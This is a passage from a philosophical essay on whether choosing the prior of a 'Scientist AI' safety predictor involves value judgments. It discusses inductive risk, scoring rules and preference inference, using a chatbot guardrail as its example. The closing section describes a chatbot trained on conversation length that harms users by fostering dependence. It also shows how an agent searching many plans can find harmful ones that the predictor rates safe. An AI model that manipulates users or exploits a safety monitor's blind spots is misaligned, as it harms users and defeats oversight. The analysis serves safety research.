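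Scientist AI divides the work in the same way. The predictor outputs a probability, and people define the harmful event and set the limit. If Jeffrey's reply succeeds, it supports the claim that the predictor itself is free of values.

But Jeffrey admitted that his proposal faced great difficulties, because it requires a satisfactory theory of how probable a hypothesis is on given evidence. Rudolf Carnap had tried to develop one, and Jeffrey mentions in a footnote that Carnap called the choice of a particular confirmation function a practical decision. A confirmation function gives every hypothesis a probability on any evidence, including none, so choosing one means choosing a prior. Jeffrey's proposal therefore still requires someone to choose a prior, even though it relieves scientists of the decision to accept a hypothesis.

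### Reporting a probability

Rudner had anticipated Jeffrey's reply, arguing that a scientist who reports a probability has accepted the hypothesis that it is correct, which again requires a value judgment. Jeffrey answered that scientists needn't accept hypotheses about probabilities either. He has a point, because someone can be 90% confident of rain without first accepting a hypothesis about her own confidence.

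Steele's *The scientist qua policy advisor makes value judgments* strengthens Rudner's argument by distinguishing private from public decisions. Whatever an adviser privately believes, she must decide what to tell others, and a wrong figure can have consequences. Winsberg's *Managing Values in Science* (2024) likewise treats recommending a probability as a decision.

When a designer enters a prior, she makes a public decision of this kind. Suppose she leans towards 50% for "never harmful" after a day's thought, but a month with the records might move her to 30% or 70%. Whether to spend the month depends on how much damage a bad prior could do. That is a value judgment, but it can determine how carefully she chooses the prior without making her favour a higher or lower figure.

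The philosopher Heather Douglas, who revived Rudner's argument in 2000, draws a related distinction. She thinks that values may affect how much evidence a scientist demands but must not take the place of evidence. She also pointed out that scientists risk harmful errors long before they report a probability. In one of her cases, researchers gave dioxin to rats, and pathologists who examined the same slides of the rats' livers disagreed about which showed tumors. Suppose that 5 of 50 slides clearly show tumors and another 6 are borderline. The tumor rate is 10% if a pathologist counts none of the borderline slides and 22% if she counts them all. Someone has to classify the slides before Bayes' rule can be applied to them. Counting the borderline slides could lead to needless regulation, and leaving them out could expose people to a dangerous chemical.

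A follower of Jeffrey would ask the pathologist for a probability that each borderline slide shows a tumor, and Jeffrey later devised a rule for updating on uncertain evidence. This approach would work for six slides, but a large study involves hundreds of such judgments, and researchers make many of them without noticing.

Steele also generalizes Rudner's assumption about how scientists have to report their results. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, for example, uses a scale, which Wendy Parker reproduces in *Values and Uncertainties in Climate Prediction, Revisited*, where "likely" means a probability of 66–100% and "very likely" means 90–100%. A scientist who is about 90% confident has to pick one of these terms, and may reasonably consider which mistake would do more damage. Scientist AI can report 89% as easily as 90%, so it avoids this problem until people turn its figures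 into advice.

Philosophers still disagree about whether Jeffrey was right. Henschen (2021), in *How strong is the argument from inductive risk?*, argues that Douglas and others have failed to refute him. *Making Uncertainties Explicit* takes a position in between, arguing that scientists can follow Jeffrey's ideal if their choices of method add little uncertainty about the probabilities themselves and nobody is likely to manipulate or misunderstand the reports. It concludes that climate science doesn't meet these conditions. A world model might meet them for a question about a well-studied drug. It would have more trouble meeting them for the question of why a user keeps returning to a chatbot, where changing the description language shifted the odds by a factor of 134 million.

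### How purposes shape a model

Justin Biddle and Eric Winsberg base a different reply to Jeffrey on how climate scientists build their models. As Parker reconstructs it, scientists calculate the probability of future warming from the spread of results across many models. Those results depend on decades of choices, such as which physical process to add next, and earlier choices limit what will work later. The evidence often doesn't settle these choices, so modelers' priorities influence them. Surface temperatures and droughts, for example, matter more to society than the average height of a pressure level in the upper atmosphere. Modelers can't now work out how each past choice should affect a probability, so they can't correct for all of them.

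This argument concerns how scientists interpret the evidence they have. Parker notes that Jeffrey's defenders already accept that values influence which evidence scientists collect.

She objects that practical reasons can also settle a choice that the evidence leaves open. A team may add a process because it already has the code, because its members know the subject, or because a leading group has done the same. Similarly, designers often use a bell curve as the prior for a neural network because it is convenient. Majszak (2025) notes that climate scientists also deal with uncertainty through tacit knowledge and intuition. So even when no value-free reason shows that a choice is right, the designer's moral or social values may not have determined it.

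Winsberg's definition of values would close this gap. He identifies values with the utilities of decision theory, the weighted preferences we must attribute to someone to make sense of her decisions as rational, whether or not she is aware of them. By that definition, a team that reuses old code values the time it saves more than the accuracy it might have gained. The critic's fourth step then follows easily but is much less informative, because every decision involves values in this sense. A chatbot user who learns that the prior involves them still doesn't know whether it helps or harms her.

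Parker also objects that the argument exaggerates the effect of values by focusing on precise probabilities. In 2007, the climate panel judged it likely that warming would fall between 40% below and 60% above the models' average projection. For an average of 3°C, that is a range of 1.8 to 4.8°C. Slightly different models would have changed a precise probability, but not necessarily the judgment "likely".

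Coarse estimates help less when a decision depends on a small probability. Parker describes a 2009 report that gave precise probabilities for future climate but advised users to rely on them only between the 10% and 90% levels. A guardrail with a 1% limit would depend on the tail of the distribution, outside that range.

Parker and Winsberg (2018) argued that modelers' priorities can influence even a Bayesian analysis when a model stands in for background knowledge. They didn't think this was especially likely to cause wishful thinking, since caring about a question doesn't favor a particular answer. Suppose the chatbot's designers spend a year modeling suicidal crises and a week on dependence. Their estimates for dependence will be less accurate, but could be too high or too low. Users at risk of dependence get worse protection, although nobody wanted the model to understate their risk.

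Winsberg and Harvard's *Scientific Models and Decision-Making* examines whether models are adequate for particular purposes. A model that must answer almost any question has no single purpose, so its designers must decide which questions it should answer most accurately. The designers also decide which actions to consider. A guardrail that can only allow or block a reply cannot suggest that the user call a friend, whatever its prior.

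### Simplicity and fit as epistemic values

Defenders of a neutral prior can admit that designers rely on values but reply that these values are harmless. In the early 1960s, the philosopher Isaac Levi argued that scientists need only consider qualities such as simplicity and explanatory power. Thomas Kuhn's 1977 list of such qualities contains accuracy, consistency, scope, simplicity and fruitfulness. Philosophers call these epistemic values because they concern knowledge rather than anyone's welfare. Hoyningen-Huene (2023) explains in *Objectivity, value-free science, and inductive risk* that the ideal of value-free science keeps non-scientific values out of the assessment of claims but allows scientific values at every stage. A simplicity prior could satisfy this ideal even though it expresses a preference.

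Not everyone counts simplicity as an epistemic value. Douglas limits epistemic values to internal consistency and accurate prediction, and regards simplicity and scope as aids to thinking. Boge's *The Epistemic Alignment Problem of Machine Learning* treats simplicity as a means to truth or understanding, and one that scientists can do without. His example is AlphaFold2, an AI system that predicts protein structures. It is complex and highly specialized, but scientists accept this because its predictions are accurate enough.

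Researchers mind that AlphaFold2 doesn't explain how proteins fold. Thais, Trotta and colleagues argue in *AI for Science Needs Scientific Alignment* (2026) that AI for science should support human understanding as well as prediction. A designer who agrees might favor theories simple enough for people to follow, even if they predict slightly less well. Someone building a guardrail would probably favor accuracy. Both epistemic aims are respectable, but they call for different priors.

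Epistemic values also don't settle which language to measure simplicity in. Carnap thought that choosing a language was a practical question, separate from the factual questions scientists then ask in it. W. V. Quine replied in 1951 that the two kinds of question differ only in degree, so if convenience decides the choice of language, it also plays a part in every scientific hypothesis. Rudner took this exchange as support for his view that scientists make value judgments. But a practical choice needn't be a moral one. An engineer who switches from inches to centimeters expresses no opinion about anyone's welfare. The choice of language can be a moral one if it makes some people's problems harder to state. For example, a designer who leaves out a short term for dependence gives theories about dependence a lower prior probability, which may harm some users.

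People can measure fit to the data in different ways, even though it looks like the safest epistemic value. A scoring rule is strictly proper if a forecaster gets the best expected score only by reporting the true probabilities, and many rules have this property. If the hypothesis space contains the correct theory, designers who use different strictly proper rules will all end up with its predictions, given enough suitable data.

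If every theory in the space is false, the choice of scoring rule can matter. In the earlier example with two false theories, the usual logarithmic score favors theory A, which is right about return visits but wrong about harm. If errors about harm count four times as much, the rule is still strictly proper, but it favors theory B, which is right about harm. A designer can't choose between these rules by accuracy alone, because the choice depends on which inaccuracies matter more. The claim that fit is a purely epistemic value is therefore easiest to defend when realizability holds.

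### Trading a prior for a loss

A short calculation shows how closely a prior can imitate a value judgment. Let B be the benefit lost by blocking a harmless conversation, L the loss from allowing a harmful one, and p the probability of harm. Blocking is better when

p × L > (1 − p) × B, or equivalently p/(1 − p) > B/L

The guardrail should therefore block when the odds of harm exceed B/L. A 1% limit corresponds to odds of 1 to 99, so it suits a designer who considers the harm 99 times as bad as a needless block. The odds of harm are the prior odds times the likelihood ratio, so the rule becomes: block when

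prior odds × likelihood ratio × L/B > 1

Raising the prior odds tenfold has the same effect on this product as raising L tenfold, whatever the evidence. Suppose the only theories are "never harmful" and "harmful from the 26th conversation on", with prior odds of 1 to 500 for delayed harm. After 25 harmless conversations, the odds are still 1 to 500.

| Designer's choice | Odds of harm | L/B | Guardrail blocks above odds of | Decision |
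|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 1 to 500 | 99 | 1 to 99 | allow |
| Prior odds ten times higher | 1 to 50 | 99 | 1 to 99 | block |
| L ten times higher | 1 to 500 | 990 | 1 to 990 | block |

An auditor who saw only the guardrail's decisions couldn't tell whether the designer thought harm more probable or thought it worse.

The match is less exact when a theory predicts harm only some of the time. After 20 harmless conversations under the half-and-half prior, raising the prior odds of the uniform half tenfold raises the odds of harm in the next conversation only about sevenfold. But some change in L would still produce the same decision.

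Mark Schervish, Teddy Seidenfeld and Joseph Kadane examined the general problem in 1990. A rational agent picks the action a with the highest expected utility:

sum over all states s of P(s) × U(a, s)

P(s) is the probability of a state s of the world, and U(a, s) is the utility of taking action a in that state. If we double the probability of one state and halve the utility of every action in it, the product P(s)U(a, s) stays the same, so the agent makes the same choices. (The probabilities no longer add up to 1, but rescaling them multiplies every action's expected utility by the same number.) We can therefore infer only the product of probability and utility from the agent's choices.

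In their example, a dollar will be worth 100, 125 or 150 yen, and a trader is indifferent between three tickets, each of which pays one dollar at a different one of these rates. If a dollar is worth the same to her in every case, she must consider the three rates equally probable. But if a yen is worth the same to her in every case, a dollar is worth more to her at the higher rates, so she must consider those rates less probable, and her probabilities are 41%, 32% and 27%. Her choices fit both descriptions, so they don't show which is right.

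Savage's theorem about consistent choices avoids this ambiguity by assuming that an outcome has the same value in every state. That assumption is doubtful for a guardrail, because another hour with the chatbot may be good for one user and bad for another who is becoming dependent on it.

Beliefs and values can still be different things even if choices don't separate them. In Winsberg's example of the practical difficulty, someone who wants to cross a road in front of a truck asks an expert whether there is time. The answer "yes" combines an estimate of when the truck will arrive with a judgment of how bad it would be to get hit. Winsberg thinks even the expert may be unable to separate the two, so scientists can't simply list their values for the public to inspect. A guardrail's designer can at least write the prior and the limit separately, but her caution may have influenced the prior.

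### Where the equivalence ends

Unlike a loss, a probability can turn out to be inaccurate. Suppose a designer believes that a certain type of conversation carries a 0.2% risk of harm, but reports 2% to be cautious. In 10,000 such conversations, we would expect about 200 cases of harm if her report were accurate and about 20 if her belief were. If reviewers find 22, they have strong evidence against the report. No number of conversations could show that L should be 99 times B instead of 990 times. People who disagree about that figure have to argue about how bad the harm is.

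Jeffrey's vaccine example shows another difference, since many people may use the same probability for different decisions. If a designer raises the prior odds of delayed harm to protect lonely users, a psychologist who asks the same model whether delayed harm occurs will get an inflated answer. If the designer raises L in the guardrail instead, the psychologist's answer doesn't change.

Scoring a probability requires outcomes, though, and these may be missing if the harm is very rare, leaves no record, or would occur only in conversations that the guardrail blocks. A cautious designer could then exaggerate the probability, and no data would show that she had. Other people would have to judge the prior by her reasons for it. The critic's argument is much stronger here than for weather forecasts or common side effects, where a designer who let her values distort the prior would soon make visibly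 bad predictions.

### Preferences and mistakes

For some questions, even an honest designer with unlimited data would have to make an assumption about what is good for someone. Suppose a user talks to a chatbot until 2 a.m. every night. She may value the conversations more than sleep, or she may want to sleep but lack the self-control to stop. Whether the chatbot harms her may depend on which is true.

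Stuart Armstrong and Sören Mindermann studied this problem in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (2017). They describe a person by a reward function R, which represents what she wants, and a planner p, which turns what she wants into behavior:

behavior = p(R)

Very different pairs can produce the same behavior. The user might be perfectly rational and want to do exactly what she does. She might want the opposite and always choose the worst way to get it. Or she might have no preferences and simply behave this way. All three pairs assign the same probability to any given record of her behavior, so no record can be evidence for one over the others.

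A simplicity prior doesn't solve the problem. Suppose the shortest description of her behavior takes K bits. Each of these three artificial pairs can be written in at most K + c bits, where c is a small constant, because describing the pair takes little more than describing the behavior. Any pair that produces the behavior needs at least about K bits, since a short program could use the pair to generate the behavior. So the realistic explanation can't be much simpler than the artificial ones. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that it is probably more complex, because it also has to specify which of her actions are mistakes. If that takes 30 extra bits, a simplicity prior makes the realistic explanation about a billion times less probable than an artificial one.

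If we asked her, her answer would also be behavior, and "I wish I could stop" is evidence of what she wants only if we assume that people usually know what they want and say so. Most people would accept this assumption, and a model trained on human writing could predict that they would describe her as lacking self-control. But the assumption doesn't come from the data or from simplicity. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that inferring people's preferences requires normative assumptions about what ought to count as a preference.

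A predictor can estimate when the user will log off tonight without these assumptions, but it needs them to infer whether the chatbot is acting against her real wishes. If they are chosen badly, no later observation of her behavior will correct them. This is probably the clearest case in which choosing a prior also specifies values, because the prior determines which of her actions count as evidence of what is good for her. Even so, the prior only shapes what the predictor infers about her preferences and doesn't give the predictor preferences of its own.

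### A wrong prior and a wrong goal

The equivalence between a prior and a loss also weakens as data accumulate. After 20 harmless conversations, switching from the Jeffreys prior to the uniform prior nearly doubles the odds of harm, so it affects the guardrail as much as nearly doubling L. If 3 of the 20 conversations do harm, the switch has the same effect as raising L by 11%. After 30 harmful conversations in 1,000, the switch is equivalent to raising L by only 1.6%. Evidence gradually corrects the prior but not L, so if the designer set L at half of what it should be, the error is just as large after 1,000 conversations.

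An agent with a wrong goal can do more damage as it becomes more capable. Suppose a company rewards its chatbot for the length of each conversation, and a user's benefit from m minutes is m − m²/60. If the chatbot can hold her attention for only 30 minutes, her benefit is 15, the maximum, so the wrong goal does no harm. If better training lets it keep her talking for 60 minutes, the benefit falls to zero, and at 90 minutes it is −45.

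A wrong prior doesn't have this effect on a system that only makes predictions. More computing power doesn't correct the error, but the system doesn't choose its predictions to push the world towards its mistakes.

The error becomes more dangerous when another system searches for plans that the predictor rates as safe. Suppose the predictor mistakes 1 in 1,000 harmful plans for safe ones, and its errors are independent. An agent that tries ten harmful plans has about a 1% chance of finding one that is rated safe. With 1,000 plans the chance is 63%, and with 10,000 it is above 99.9%. The search is much easier if the errors share a cause. If the prior assigns too little probability to users slowly becoming dependent, a chatbot trained to keep them talking could learn to make them dependent, just as it could if its designers had forgotten to count dependence as harm.
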